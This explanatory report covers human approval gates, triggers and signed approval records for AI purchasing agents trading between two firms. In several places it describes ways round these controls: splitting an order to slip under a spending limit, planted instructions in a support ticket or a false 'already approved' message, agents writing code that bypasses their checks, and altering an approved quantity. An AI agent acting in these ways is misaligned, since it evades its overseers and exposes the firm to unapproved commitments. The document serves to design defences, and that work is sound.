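In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms published a more specific proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when to bring in a person and what to record about each decision, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. These agents might make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications, as Fintech News Singapore describes.

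SAFR is based on the premise that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice. Charltons Quantum describes its solution as a set of checkpoints that verify and record a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Software can do the checking, so a checkpoint is a human gate only when it refers the action to a human reviewer. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS supervisors expect. A bank can use it as a design but has no duty to follow it.

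The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has called for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval. Its final guidance also dropped a suggestion from the June 2026 draft that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*. The board warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping the suggestion was sensible, because a firm can't count on an agent to know, as most employees would, that it shouldn't split an order to fit a spending limit.

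Outside finance, the broadest statement is the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 contributors from AI companies, universities, government safety institutes and other organizations in 13 countries produced it after a meeting in May that year. It is a scientific document and is not binding, but its companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, and the last is human oversight.

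The companion report accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Developers should build agents that can pause and ask for a decision, and deployers should choose where to use approval, live monitoring, batch review or help from other AI systems. The report also notes that AI companies have warned of approval fatigue.

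Deployers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, an approach the Consensus calls graduated autonomy. This makes sense for routine orders from a known supplier. It is riskier when the counterparty changes, because A's agent may have handled 500 orders well without having dealt with a sales agent that lies about its stock.

The Consensus does consider agents that work across organisational boundaries. It makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for maintaining coherent oversight. That works if A's agent delegates tasks to other agents under A's direction. In the pump order, however, neither firm coordinates both agents. An online marketplace could take on the role if the two firms traded through it, but otherwise there is no such operator. The companion report lists the governance of multiple agents as a pressing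 open problem.

### Putting the second gate in the contract

The rules place the person differently, and none of them requires an approver on each side of the same exchange.

| Rule or guidance | Who provides the person | For which decisions | With what powers | The other side's gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UETA and the UNCITRAL Model Law | Nobody has to | None | None | Left to the parties |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The deployer | High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Monitor, override, reverse and stop | Not required |
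| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | The deployer | Acting on a remote biometric match | Two people must each confirm | Not required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the decision | Significant decisions about individuals | Change the decision | Not required, though SCHUFA can make the sender of a score responsible |
| MAS guidelines | The financial institution | Those it selects according to risk | Depend on the institution's controls | Focus on the institution's own use of AI |
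| SAFR (voluntary) | The financial institution | Actions that a checkpoint refers to a person | Review before the action | Focus on the institution's own agents |
| Financial Stability Board | The financial institution | Actions that meet a risk-based trigger | Approve before the action | Focus on the institution's own agents |
| Singapore Consensus (voluntary) | The deployer | Points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity | Approve, change or refuse, or monitor | Coherent oversight by whoever coordinates the agents |

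A and B can create the missing duty themselves by contract. UNCITRAL's guide says that a contract may require human involvement in an action, and that the lack of it may then be a ground for denying the action legal effect. The firms' standing agreement could provide that no order above $50,000 binds either firm until a named person at each has confirmed it. B could then check for the confirmation without needing to know A's internal limits. The clause would have to treat split deliveries as one order, or A's agent could get around it the same way as before.

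American law gives another reason to agree on checks in advance. Under Section 10 of UETA, two parties can agree on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors in the records they exchange. If only one party follows the procedure, it can avoid the effect of any error that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose firms A and B agree to compare quantities before an order becomes final. A does so, B doesn't, and an order for 400 pumps reaches B's system as 440. If B's check would have revealed the error, A can avoid the larger order. It is less clear whether a manager's general review of a deal would count as a security procedure, so the agreement should specify what each side has to compare.

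These clauses can also let a firm back out of a deal it merely regrets. If the price of pumps falls after the agents agree, A's manager could withhold her confirmation and buy elsewhere. B might reasonably want a deadline for her decision, or the same freedom to withdraw until she decides.

If the firms have no standing agreement, A can still state in its enquiry that no order binds it until its purchasing manager confirms the order. In a country that has adopted Article 8, that statement would also make it harder for B to claim that it had no reason to doubt an unconfirmed order. A can also refuse to buy from a supplier that won't provide its own reviewer.

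## Which actions must stop for a person

Since the law leaves most of the choice to the firms, A and B each need a rule for which actions their software should hold. Bad orders go out unseen if the rule is too loose, but a rule that is too strict sends the reviewer so many requests that she stops reading them closely.

### Forbid, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that sorts each proposed action in three stages. The software first blocks any action on a list of forbidden actions. It then lets any action on a second list go ahead automatically. Anything on neither list goes to a person.

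A's rule might look like this:

- Forbidden: paying into a bank account that isn't in A's supplier records, or showing one supplier's quote to another.
- Automatic: asking an approved supplier for a price, or ordering up to $50,000 of goods from one.
- Everything else: the purchasing manager decides.

The $250,000 pump order breaks no prohibition, but it is too large for the automatic list, so it goes to the manager.

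The order of the stages matters because an action can match both lists. If an approved supplier asks for payment for a $30,000 purchase into an unknown account, the software blocks the purchase only because it checks the forbidden list first.

A person should also review any action that the other stages don't cover. If A instead listed the actions to hold and allowed all others, its agent could offer B some old pumps in part exchange without review, because nobody had thought to list part exchanges. Under the three-stage rule, the manager would see the offer before it went out. The manager would also get some harmless requests in the first weeks, until A had added the common ones to its automatic list. Huang and Zhou warn that broad categories stop safe actions and very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

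*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a protocol for holding agents' actions in which a manager's approval cannot override a prohibition. After a person approves an action, the software checks the policy again and blocks the action if it is forbidden. So even if B really has changed banks, A's manager can't release the payment just by approving it. Someone must first verify the new account and update the supplier record.

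### What to judge an action by

Huang and Zhou classify actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. A's agent can rewrite a draft freely, but once B has the acceptance, A needs B's agreement to cancel. A can undo some actions only for a limited time. With a 24-hour cancellation clause, A can cancel Monday's order on Monday evening but not on Wednesday.

The possible harm may have little to do with the price, since a $40 seal made of the wrong material could shut down a plant. Sato therefore makes review compulsory in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations, and no operator can switch it off. Operators can add other fields.

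Money is easier to enforce, because every order has a total. Choosing the limit takes some arithmetic. Take the earlier figures, with a review that costs $10 and catches 70% of mistakes, and suppose that a mistaken order costs A 10% of its value. If *p* is the share of orders that are mistaken and *V* is the value of an order, a review pays for itself when:

0.7 × *p* × 0.1*V* > $10

If 2% of orders are mistaken, any order above about $7,100 should go to the manager. A's limit of $50,000 makes sense only if its agent gets about three orders in a thousand wrong. This calculation assumes that the manager catches 70% of mistakes at any limit, but she might catch fewer if a lower limit sent her more requests.

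A spending limit doesn't prevent A from disclosing data, because sending an enquiry is free. A needs a separate rule for each kind of data and recipient, which might let B have the site's address but not the staff rota. Sato would also hold any action that depends on a person's consent if that consent is missing or has expired.

A can use its own records to identify novel actions. It might hold the first order from any supplier, a delivery to a new site, or a price more than 20% above or below the last one it paid. Sato adds two signs of unusual activity: the agent has retried the same action more than three times, or it attempts something other than what it declared. For example, if A's agent declares a price request and then submits an order, the software holds the order.

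An agent can add a stop by reporting doubt, but it should not be able to remove one by reporting confidence. Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence.

Finally, it matters whether an action leaves the organisation, because A can then no longer correct a mistake alone. Holding every outgoing message for approval would stop even a question about the diameter of a pipe, so it makes more sense to apply stricter versions of the other rules to whatever leaves A. For example, A's agent might share a maintenance plan freely inside A but need approval to send any part of it to B.

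### Two published schemes

Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, observes that most rules for agents simply permit or block an action, with no uniform way to state how much assurance it needs beforehand. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a simple grading. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers:

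- Autonomous: low-risk, reversible actions, which go ahead.
- Notify: medium-risk actions, which go ahead while the operator is made aware of them.
- Approve: high-risk or irreversible actions, which need a person's explicit approval.

An automatic filter removes policy violations before they reach the reviewer, which leaves her the ambiguous cases. This resembles Huang and Zhou's first stage.

Only the approve tier is a human gate. If A puts an order in the notify tier and has no right to cancel it, A's manager only learns that A has bought something. Taken literally, "irreversible" covers every message to B, because A can't unsend any of them, so every enquiry would need approval. A has to ask instead whether the consequences of the message are both lasting and serious. AWS gives no figures for low, medium or high risk, so the operator has to supply those as well.

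Sato's draft starts from the reasons for stopping. Its first five trigger classes are these:

| Trigger class | What sets it off | Example at A |
|---|---|---|
| Policy routing | A rule says that this kind of action needs a person | An order exceeds $50,000 |
| Agent's declared uncertainty | The agent marks its request as needing human judgement | The agent can't tell whether a pump fits A's pipes |
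| Proximity threshold | A monitored value, state or pattern of events reaches a set point | The month's spending reaches $45,000 |
| Mission validity failure | The task the agent is working on is no longer active | A cancels the project that needed the pumps |
| Jurisdictional conflict | The software can't satisfy the laws of two places at once | One country requires A to keep a record that another requires it to delete |

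In the second class, the agent's request for help stops the action even if policy would have permitted it. In the last two classes, the reviewer can't just approve the action. For instance, if A has cancelled the project, the reviewer may end the session, postpone the decision or restrict the agent to cleaning up.

Sato has since added five classes, and the version Sato published on 5 September 2026 keeps all ten. Two of the additions cover evidence of grave harm or lawbreaking that an agent comes across in its data. The other three cover a budget that is too small for the task, running low, or used up.

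The two schemes fit together fairly well. AWS grades actions by their consequences, and A could turn its approve tier into a policy-routing rule of the kind Sato describes. Sato's thresholds can likewise either block or notify. AWS's tiers lack a stop triggered by a change in circumstances, such as a cancelled project, when the agent's next action looks ordinary. Sato mostly leaves the operator to decide which actions are risky enough for a rule.

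Neither scheme has much authority. AWS's page is a vendor's advice, built around its own products, and Sato submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual. Sato also leaves open how a hold at one organisation should carry over to another, which is what A and B would most need to know.

### Triggers for the pump order

A and B have different triggers because A's main risk is in what it spends and B's is in what it promises to make. The limits for B below are invented for the example.

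| Crossing | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Automatic to an approved supplier. Hold if the supplier is new or the message has an attachment. | Automatic. Hold if a new customer asks for credit. |
| Offer | Automatic to receive. Hold any request to sign or pay outside the usual channel. | Hold a binding offer above $100,000, or one that would use over half the month's capacity. |
| Acceptance | Hold above $50,000. | Automatic if it matches the offer B made. Hold if any term differs. |
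| Delivery data | Automatic for the address, the unloading hours and the listed contact. Hold other staff details. | Automatic for arranging the delivery. Forbid any other use. |
| At any time | Hold if A cancels the project or the agent asks for help. | Hold if a production line fails or the agent asks for help. |

If B is an approved supplier and nothing unusual happens, the order stops twice. B's sales manager decides on the offer and A's purchasing manager decides on the acceptance. The other six possible reviews don't take place.

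### Six orders of $41,667

A's agent could buy the same 400 pumps in six orders averaging $41,667. Each order is under $50,000, so A's manager never sees any of them. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid her, since B's agent might have suggested six deliveries with a separate order for each. The split also bypasses B's gate, because each offer is well below $100,000.

The remedy is a cumulative limit. Let *S* be the amount that A's agent has committed without approval in the past 30 days, and *x* the value of the next order. The software lets the order through only if:

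*S* + *x* ≤ $50,000

The first order, for 67 pumps, costs $41,875 and passes. The second would bring the total to $83,750, so it stops. B needs a similar count of what it has offered each customer.

All of A's agents must share one total, or six agents could place one order each. The software must also reserve the money as it checks each order. Otherwise it could check six simultaneous orders against a total of zero. Orders the manager has approved should stay out of *S*, because a single approved $250,000 order would otherwise stop every small purchase for a month. Since an agent could still place one order every 31 days, A also needs a limit for the whole project.

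Sato's budget triggers could catch the split before the first order. If the estimated cost of a whole task exceeds the remaining budget, the software stops the task before it begins. By default it also warns a person when the agent has used 80% of the budget, and it halts the agent when nothing is left. Sato writes about resources such as tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, but A could apply the same checks to dollars. An estimate of $250,000 for the pumps would then reach the manager at the start. If the estimate were far too low, the later checks would still apply.

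### A harmless step in a harmful series

Suppose another supplier, firm D, quotes A $610 a pump, and A promises to keep the quote confidential. A's agent reads the quote and then writes to B, "Could you do $610?" A permits its agent to read quotes and to bargain. The message doesn't name D or include any document, but it gives D's price to a competitor. The forbidden list covers this disclosure, but a filter that checks only the message can't detect it.

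Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules must therefore take account of the agent's path, meaning the steps it has taken so far. They describe a policy as a function that gives the probability of a violation:

probability of violation = *f*(agent, path so far, next action, state of the organisation)

A might set this value at 0.01 for an ordinary message to B and at 0.3 for a message to B after the agent has read another supplier's quote, and hold anything above 0.1 for approval. The function always gives the same result for the same inputs. Ordinary access control doesn't take the order of actions into account. It can check that the agent may read quotes and may send email, but not that the agent is about to send an email just after reading a quote.

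A rule like this will hold many harmless messages, because the agent usually has to read several quotes before it can bargain. A could instead have one agent compare the quotes, the manager set a target price, and a second agent that has never seen the quotes write to B. The software would still need to monitor both agents together because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, two agents can jointly break a rule that neither breaks alone.

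Their conceptual paper reports no experiments and lists the calibration of such probabilities as an open problem. Similarly, Sato's draft does not yet specify how to recognise a prohibited pattern before any single observation crosses a threshold. For now, A can write rules only for the dangerous combinations it has thought of. A also sees only its own agents' steps, so it may miss a series that runs partly through B's systems.

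### A confident mistake

Suppose A holds orders for a person to approve when its agent's confidence is below 0.8. The agent misreads B's offer of cast-iron pumps as stainless steel and gives the order a score of 0.97. The rule lets the mistaken order through without review because the misreading caused both the mistake and the high score.

Sato notes that a score can also go wrong when a model is poorly calibrated, faces a situation unlike its training, or responds to text that someone wrote to manipulate it. The draft's budget, harm and lawbreaking triggers must therefore work from observable conditions, whether or not the agent reports doubt. For the pumps, A's software could compare the material in B's offer with the material in A's enquiry and hold the offer if they differ.

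The scores are still worth recording. If they were well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 orders scored at 0.95 would be right. If A checks 100 of these orders and finds only 80 right, the agent is overconfident. Sato would also log each time a trigger fires when the agent reported no doubt, and would have someone review any agent for which this keeps happening.

### A permission that nobody withdrew

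In January, A's manager allows the agent to buy up to $5,000 of seals a month from B for a repair project without asking. The project ends in April, but nobody withdraws the permission. By the end of December, A may have spent another $40,000 on seals it doesn't need. Each month's purchases are within the limit, so checking the 30-day total would not catch them.

The manager should have given the permission an expiry date and tied it to the project. The software also has to check the date and the project before every purchase, not only when the project starts. Sato's mission trigger would help too. When A marks the project as finished, the software stops the agent, and a person can't approve further purchases under the old task.

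A permission that expires halfway through a purchase can cause trouble. In Sato's draft, a reviewer can put a time limit on the conditions of an approval. An action that begins before the limit may finish, but later actions can't rely on those conditions.

Sato requires a written reason and a review date for each policy that sends actions to a person, with an alert when the review is overdue. Standing permissions need this even more, because a forgotten permission produces no requests and so nobody has a reason to look at it. If A forgets an unnecessary hold, the manager keeps getting pointless requests and will probably complain.

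### Why the rule belongs outside the agent

A could write all of these triggers as instructions in its agent's prompt. Kaptein and colleagues argue that this makes a violation less likely but can't prevent one, because nothing stops the action if the model doesn't follow the instruction. Suppose the agent stops for approval on 99% of orders above its spending limit, and its lapses are independent. Over 100 such orders, the chance that it places at least one without approval is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

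The risk is greater when A's agent deals with outsiders, because their messages enter the model as text alongside A's instructions. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' scenarios, a customer service agent opens a support ticket containing planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data. A message from B claiming that A's manager has already approved the order might mislead A's agent in the same way. The message would not affect software that compares $250,000 with $50,000 and looks for the manager's approval in A's own records.

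Checks built into the agent's own program are better than a prompt but still weak. An agent that can write code might write code that bypasses them, and A can't audit or update them separately from the agent. AWS instead enforces its tiers at a gateway, a program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. Sato likewise puts the hold in a separate component that the agent can't refuse and other software can't suppress. By contrast, the expired CHEQ draft, which three individuals submitted to the IETF, relies on the agent to ask for confirmation.

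An outside check still depends on the information it gets. It can compare an order's total with a limit, but if A's agent emails "we'll take all 400", there may be no total to compare. A can deal with this by agreeing with B that only a structured order form, with the price and quantity in fixed fields, commits either firm. A must also make sure that its agent can submit that form only through the gateway and can't edit the limit.

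## How an approval is requested and tied to an action

A's gateway has stopped the $250,000 acceptance, and A's purchasing manager must decide whether to approve it. She can decide well only if the request shows her the real order. Her approval must apply only to that order. Otherwise she could approve 400 pumps and find that A has bought 500.

### One request, from hold to record

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism covers the whole life of a request. Applied to the pump order, the version of 10 June 2026, which Sato has since revised, would work roughly like this:

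| State | Pump order |
|---|---|
| Held | At 10:00, the gateway stops the acceptance. |
| Sent | It sends an approval request to the purchasing manager. |
| Seen | She opens the request at 11:20. |
| Decided | She gives her decision at 11:30. |
| Executed or expired | The gateway sends the acceptance, or the time limit passes and the acceptance does not go out. |
| Recorded | The log shows what stopped the order, who decided and when. |

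Sato calls the hold a "pending" state. While it lasts, the gateway rejects every step that would change the order, even one that A's policy would normally allow. A's agent can still read the order and plan what to do next, but it can't, for example, amend the delivery date. If something else happens in the meantime, such as A's monthly spending reaching its warning level, the gateway adds this to the open request and sends it to the manager again, so that she can consider both facts in one decision.

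The request goes to the first reviewer on a list that A has drawn up. Sato doesn't specify the channel, so it could be an email or a phone app. If delivery fails, the gateway immediately sends the request to the next reviewer. The request contains the reviewers' contact details, so the agent never receives it and is told only that its action is waiting for approval.

"Seen" is the hardest state to record. Sato's log shows whether the message was delivered, but not whether the manager opened it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging when the system notified the reviewer and when she replied. The time between the two is the most she could have spent reading. If she replies after four seconds, she can't have read much, but if she replies after 90 minutes, A can infer very little about how much she read.

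When a policy caused the hold, the request also points to the written reason that Sato requires for that policy, with a citation if the reason is a regulation or contract. The manager can see that the order exceeds the $50,000 limit and look up why A has that limit.

Sato gives her five main options: approve the order, approve it with conditions, tell the agent to do something else, end the agent's session, or ask for more time. If she remembers the 150 pumps at the closed site, she can tell the agent to order 250. The gateway checks that instruction against A's policy too. If the policy forbids it, she can give another answer to the same request.

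The list has no option to refuse, except for tasks whose estimated cost exceeds the budget before they start. A manager who doesn't want the pumps has to name another action or end the whole session. Ending the session requires a written reason, including a safety basis, but approving the order requires none. That makes approval the easiest answer, which it shouldn't be for a $250,000 order. A should add a simple refusal and ask for a sentence of explanation with every approval above the limit.

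Sato calls the written reason a Decision Rationale Record. It has a category, an explanation and an optional reference, such as a contract clause, and nobody can change it afterwards. The gateway checks that the manager has filled in the required fields, but not whether her reasons make sense, so the explanation "looks fine" would pass. If reviewers often choose the category "insufficient context", this shows that A's requests leave out too much.

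In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) describe a shared workspace where people and agents hand work to each other and a log records each step. The workspace's state and log must change together or not at all. Otherwise, a crash between the two changes could leave A with an order that is missing from the log.

CHAP also records the reviewer's edits. If the manager cuts the order to 300, the log keeps the agent's version, her change and her reason. She can mark whether she improved the wording of the agent's decision or replaced it with a different decision. Shahid and colleagues point out that these two kinds of edit call for different fixes. Frequent rewording suggests that the agent decides well but explains its decisions badly, whereas the decisions themselves are probably poor if the manager often replaces them.

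### When nobody answers

The manager may be on holiday, so Sato's draft gives each person on the list a time limit of at least 60 seconds. A must choose beforehand what the gateway does when that time runs out. It can pass the request to the next person, keep the order on hold, end the agent's session or approve the order automatically. Once everyone on the list has run out of time, the gateway can only keep the hold or end the session, and it keeps the hold if A hasn't chosen.

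Each person may ask once for more time, up to the length of the original limit. If three people have two hours each and all of them ask for two more, the request can stay open for 3 × (2 + 2) = 12 hours. B's offer has to stay open at least that long, or it will lapse while A's managers pass the request along. A should therefore set the limits by working backwards from B's deadline.

Under refusal by default, an unanswered acceptance doesn't go out. Under proceeding by default, it does. To compare them, take the earlier assumptions that 2% of orders are mistaken and that a mistaken order costs A 10% of its value, here $25,000. Letting an unanswered order through then costs A $500 on average. Blocking it costs A whatever it loses by missing a sound deal, *D*, in 98% of cases. Refusal is cheaper when:

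0.98 × *D* < 0.02 × $25,000

This holds if *D* is below about $510. Buying 400 pumps elsewhere for $2 more each would cost $800 extra, so on these figures A should let the order through.

The figures make automatic approval look better than it is, though, because a gate holds unusual orders, and mistakes are probably more common among them. If 10% of held orders are mistaken, refusal is cheaper for any *D* up to about $2,800. Automatic approval also lets an order past the gate just because the manager is away. A rarely has to choose between approving an order unseen and losing the deal, because a deputy can decide.

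The published designs mostly favour refusal. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer or senior management, or falling back on a safe outcome, typically blocking the action. Sato bars automatic approval for any action that a policy sent to a person, including the pump order, and for any action the operator has classed as high-value.

In *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), each request includes a default outcome that applies if nobody replies, and the agent signs the whole request. In one example, an agent asks to release a payment to a vendor, the approver has 600 seconds to reply, and the default is refusal. Nobody replies, so the payment isn't released. The service that delivers the requests then signs a record of the timeout, so there is evidence even when nobody replies.

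Kumaresan's design is meant to withstand a dishonest delivery service. The service can't forge an approver's signature, and if it withholds a request, the default applies. This protects A only if the default is refusal, since a default of approval would let the service get any order approved by withholding the request.

If nobody answers a request, the better default is whichever outcome A could still correct the next day, which isn't always refusal. Suppose A's agent discovers that it has ordered cast-iron pumps and asks permission to cancel, with three hours of the 24-hour cancellation period left. If nobody answers and the gateway refuses, A keeps the wrong pumps. A can reasonably choose to let actions that limit damage proceed by default.

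If A cancels the project while the request is waiting, Sato's gateway ends the session, withdraws the request and notifies everyone who received it.

### What the reviewer has to see

AWS counts it as a common mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. For the pump order, the manager needs at least:

- **The exact action.** Accept firm B's offer of 400 stainless steel pumps at $625 each, $250,000 in total, unloaded at A's site by 31 March. She should be able to open the message and its attachments as they will go out.
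- **The evidence.** B's full offer, the other quotes, the last price A paid, and the stock record with the date of its last update.
- **What A can't undo.** Once the message goes out, A owes B $250,000. After 24 hours it can cancel only if B agrees.
- **The alternatives.** Order fewer pumps, buy from firm D at $610, ask B for more time, or buy nothing.

The date on the stock record may matter most. The record can't show the 150 pumps at the closed site, but if she sees that it was last updated six weeks ago, she has a reason to call the warehouse.

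Some published examples contain much less information. *Introducing A2H* (2026) presents a protocol from the communications company Twilio for sending agents' requests to people. Its sample text message asks the user to approve a $450 flight from San Francisco to New York, but doesn't give the date or say whether the ticket is refundable. The summary in Kumaresan's payment example mentions a vendor payout but gives neither the vendor nor the amount. These are short illustrations, but a real reviewer who received them would have to approve without knowing these details or look them up elsewhere.

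Sato's request includes the agent's goal, the action it wants to take, its stated confidence, the current state of the order and what the agent could do next if the manager approves. It needs a package of evidence only when the agent has come across serious harm or lawbreaking, and a package of alternatives only when a budget is the problem.

The budget package shows how useful alternatives can be. In Sato's example, a user asks an agent to research a subject, write a report and email it to clients. The whole task needs 95,000 tokens, but only 45,000 are left. The request offers three choices: stop after the research (40,000 tokens), pay for more tokens, or wait seven hours until the budget resets. A manager reviewing the pump order would benefit from a similar list, but the draft doesn't require one for an order that exceeds a spending limit, so A would have to add it.

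All of this is too much for a phone notification. AWS advises operators to store the full material before sending the notice and to let the reviewer open it through the login she uses to approve or refuse. The main points should come first. Sato also limits personal data in the request to what the reviewer needs, so the site contact's phone number shouldn't appear in a request about price.

### Why the agent's own summary is not enough

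If A's agent misread cast iron as stainless steel, it will probably write "stainless steel" in its summary too. A manager who reads only the summary then approves the mistake she was supposed to catch. The summary may also repeat a false claim from an outside message.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) treats the agent's explanation as an unverified claim and limits it to 280 characters. The manager's screen must show the explanation as plain text without links, visibly separate from the order and labeled as the agent's own claim. The agent can also give one of six standard reasons for asking, such as the size of the order or an unfamiliar counterparty. A's software must not relax a limit or skip an approver because of anything the agent wrote.

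The order details shown to the manager must come from the message that the gateway will send. Schrock considers a false display the gravest risk in the protocol, where the manager believes she is signing for one order while her device signs for another. The signing program must therefore build the display from the same data it uses for the signature. Above a threshold that A chooses, the main figures must also reach her by a second route, such as a message from the system that will place the order. She can then check that both show 400 pumps and $250,000.

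Schrock concedes that even with these measures, a signature can't prove that the manager saw the right order unless she has a display that nobody else controls. But the receipt keeps the full terms she signed, so A can later compare them with what it sent.

The summary is still worth having. If the agent writes "400 stainless steel pumps" and the terms beneath it specify cast iron, the contradiction should make the manager stop.

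### Tying the approval to 400 pumps

Clicking "approve" normally creates a database entry, which somebody can usually edit. In one arrangement AWS describes, the reviewer uses an approval app that holds the credentials and reports her decision to the waiting system. This is convenient, but A has to trust the app to report her decision correctly and match it to the right order.

A digital signature reduces the need for that trust. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone can use to check her signatures. Schrock combines the signature with a digest, a code that the SHA-256 algorithm computes from a piece of data. The digest is always 256 bits long, and the same data always gives the same digest. The chance that two different orders share a digest by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

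For the pump order, Schrock's procedure would work like this:

1. The gateway writes out the terms in a fixed form: buyer, seller, product, quantity 400, unit price 625.00, total 250000.00, delivery terms. The form has to be exact, because "625" and "625.00" produce different digests.
2. It computes the digest of those terms, which can be written *H*(400).
3. It adds the identities of the agent and the manager, the version of A's policy, an expiry time and a random number that works only once.
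4. The manager's device shows her the terms. After she confirms with a fingerprint or a PIN, the device signs a digest of everything from step 3. Her private key never leaves the device.
5. Before the acceptance goes out, the gateway computes the digest again from the outgoing message. It checks the signature, the expiry time and that nobody has used the number, and then marks the number as used.

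In short:

approval = signature with the manager's key over SHA-256(*H*(400), agent, manager, policy, expiry, number)

Suppose B's agent offers free delivery on 500 pumps, and A's agent changes the quantity in the approved message from 400 to 500. The total rises to $312,500. At step 5, the gateway computes *H*(500), which doesn't match the *H*(400) that the manager signed, so it blocks the message. Nobody has to notice the change or judge whether it matters. A's agent needs a new approval for 500 pumps.

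The other parts of the approval catch other problems:

| After the approval | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent raises the quantity to 500 | The digest differs | Blocked |
| A network fault makes the agent send the order twice | The number has already served once | Second copy blocked |
| The agent sends the order a day late | The approval has expired | Blocked |
| A issues a stricter purchasing policy | The manager signed under the old version | Blocked |
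| Someone swaps the attached specification for one that says cast iron | Nothing, if the terms don't cover the attachment | Sent |

The last row shows the method's main weakness, which is that a digest protects only the data it is computed from. A must therefore add a digest of every attachment to the terms.

The method is also strict, so the approval no longer works if B drops its price by even one cent. A could have the manager sign a range instead, such as up to 400 pumps at up to $625, and let software check that the order falls within it. Approving a range starts to resemble granting a standing permission, which AWS accepts for routine work if the permission covers a narrow set of actions and the operator can withdraw it.

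Sato's draft also uses signatures, but ties them less closely to the order. The manager signs the request's identification number, her own identifier, her decision and the time. The gateway separately signs the request, which describes the action but doesn't have to include a digest of the action's exact terms. The link between her signature and 400 pumps therefore depends on the gateway's records. If she approves on condition that the agent buys no more than 300, her signature doesn't cover that limit either.

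Somebody must also keep a list of which key belongs to which manager. If the company that runs the approval service controls this list alone, it can add its own key under a manager's name and use it to approve orders. Schrock therefore requires A either to sign the list or to have its own people confirm each new entry. The rules also stop an agent from approving its own action and require several approvers to be distinct, but they can't detect one person who has registered under two names.

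The check in step 5 works best in the system that carries out the action. If A's ordering system refuses every order without a valid approval, only someone who controls that system can bypass the check. A gateway in front of the ordering system protects against the agent's mistakes, but staff who control the code could bypass it. The weakest arrangement produces records but doesn't block any orders. Schrock requires operators to state in each receipt which of these three arrangements they use.

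B could check the approval as well. If the firms' agreement requires a named person at each firm to confirm large orders, B's system can check for the signature of A's manager before it reserves any pumps. B would need her public key and good reason to believe it is hers.

### Matching records at both firms

The manager's signature settles what A approved. It doesn't settle what B received or agreed to, so the two firms' logs may still disagree. Older standards for signed business messages can prove that a message arrived, but they don't record what the receiver did about it. Mih's revised draft of July 2026 has each firm sign its part of the exchange:

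1. A signs a request that names B and contains a digest of the order, a random number and a period of validity.
2. B checks that the request really comes from A and tests it against its own rules.
3. B signs a reply with a digest of A's request, the result of every test and the outcome. The possible outcomes include "executed", "denied", "expired" and "escalated".
4. Each firm signs an acknowledgement that it has received the other's record.

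If B's system holds an order for 440, its digest doesn't match A's. Mih then requires B to reject the exchange and record a denial. B also has to fix the list of tests that applied and give a result for each one, including any it didn't run, so that it can't leave out a test the order failed.

B may sign only one reply to each request. If it signs "escalated" as soon as its sales manager gets involved, it can't sign "executed" for the same request when he agrees two hours later. B should wait for his decision before it signs. Otherwise, A has to send a new request.

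None of these steps requires a person. To turn them into a two-sided gate, A could attach its manager's signed approval to the request, and B could attach its manager's approval to the reply. Both managers and both firms would then have signed the same digest. Mih's draft mentions Schrock's receipts as records the exchange can refer to, but doesn't require them.

Such a record proves that A's key signed a request for 400 pumps at $625 and that B's key signed a reply to exactly that request. Neither firm can later pass off different terms as the original ones. The firms can also register their records with an independent log so that outsiders can check them. Registration may reveal that A and B trade with each other, so Mih recommends registering coded commitments instead of readable names. Even then, somebody might piece together a firm's customer list.

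But a genuine record can still be false. B can sign a statement that it has 400 pumps in stock when it has 200. Both firms can sign for a delivery that never took place. Two managers can sign the same delivery date but read it differently. An acknowledgement shows only that a firm received the other's record, not that it agrees with it. If B disagrees, it has to say so in a further record.

The signatures don't prove that either manager understood the order, or even read it. Shahid and colleagues state that their protocol can't stop a person from approving without reading. A signature also remains mathematically valid if A discovers a week later that somebody had stolen the key, so B has to look up the key's current status to find out whether it is still good.

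Sometimes only half of the record exists. Mih distinguishes three cases: the request may never have arrived, B received it but didn't answer in time, or B refused to sign anything. None of these means B turned down the order. If A's software can't sign requests at all, B may go ahead when its own policy allows, but it must mark the record as weaker evidence.

### A pause that stops at A's boundary

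While A's manager considers the order, B's agent receives no reply. It might treat the silence as a refusal and sell the pumps to someone else, or reserve them for a buyer who never comes back. Sato's gateway can pass a pause on to related agents within its own domain. The draft lists passing the pause into another organisation's domain as an open issue.

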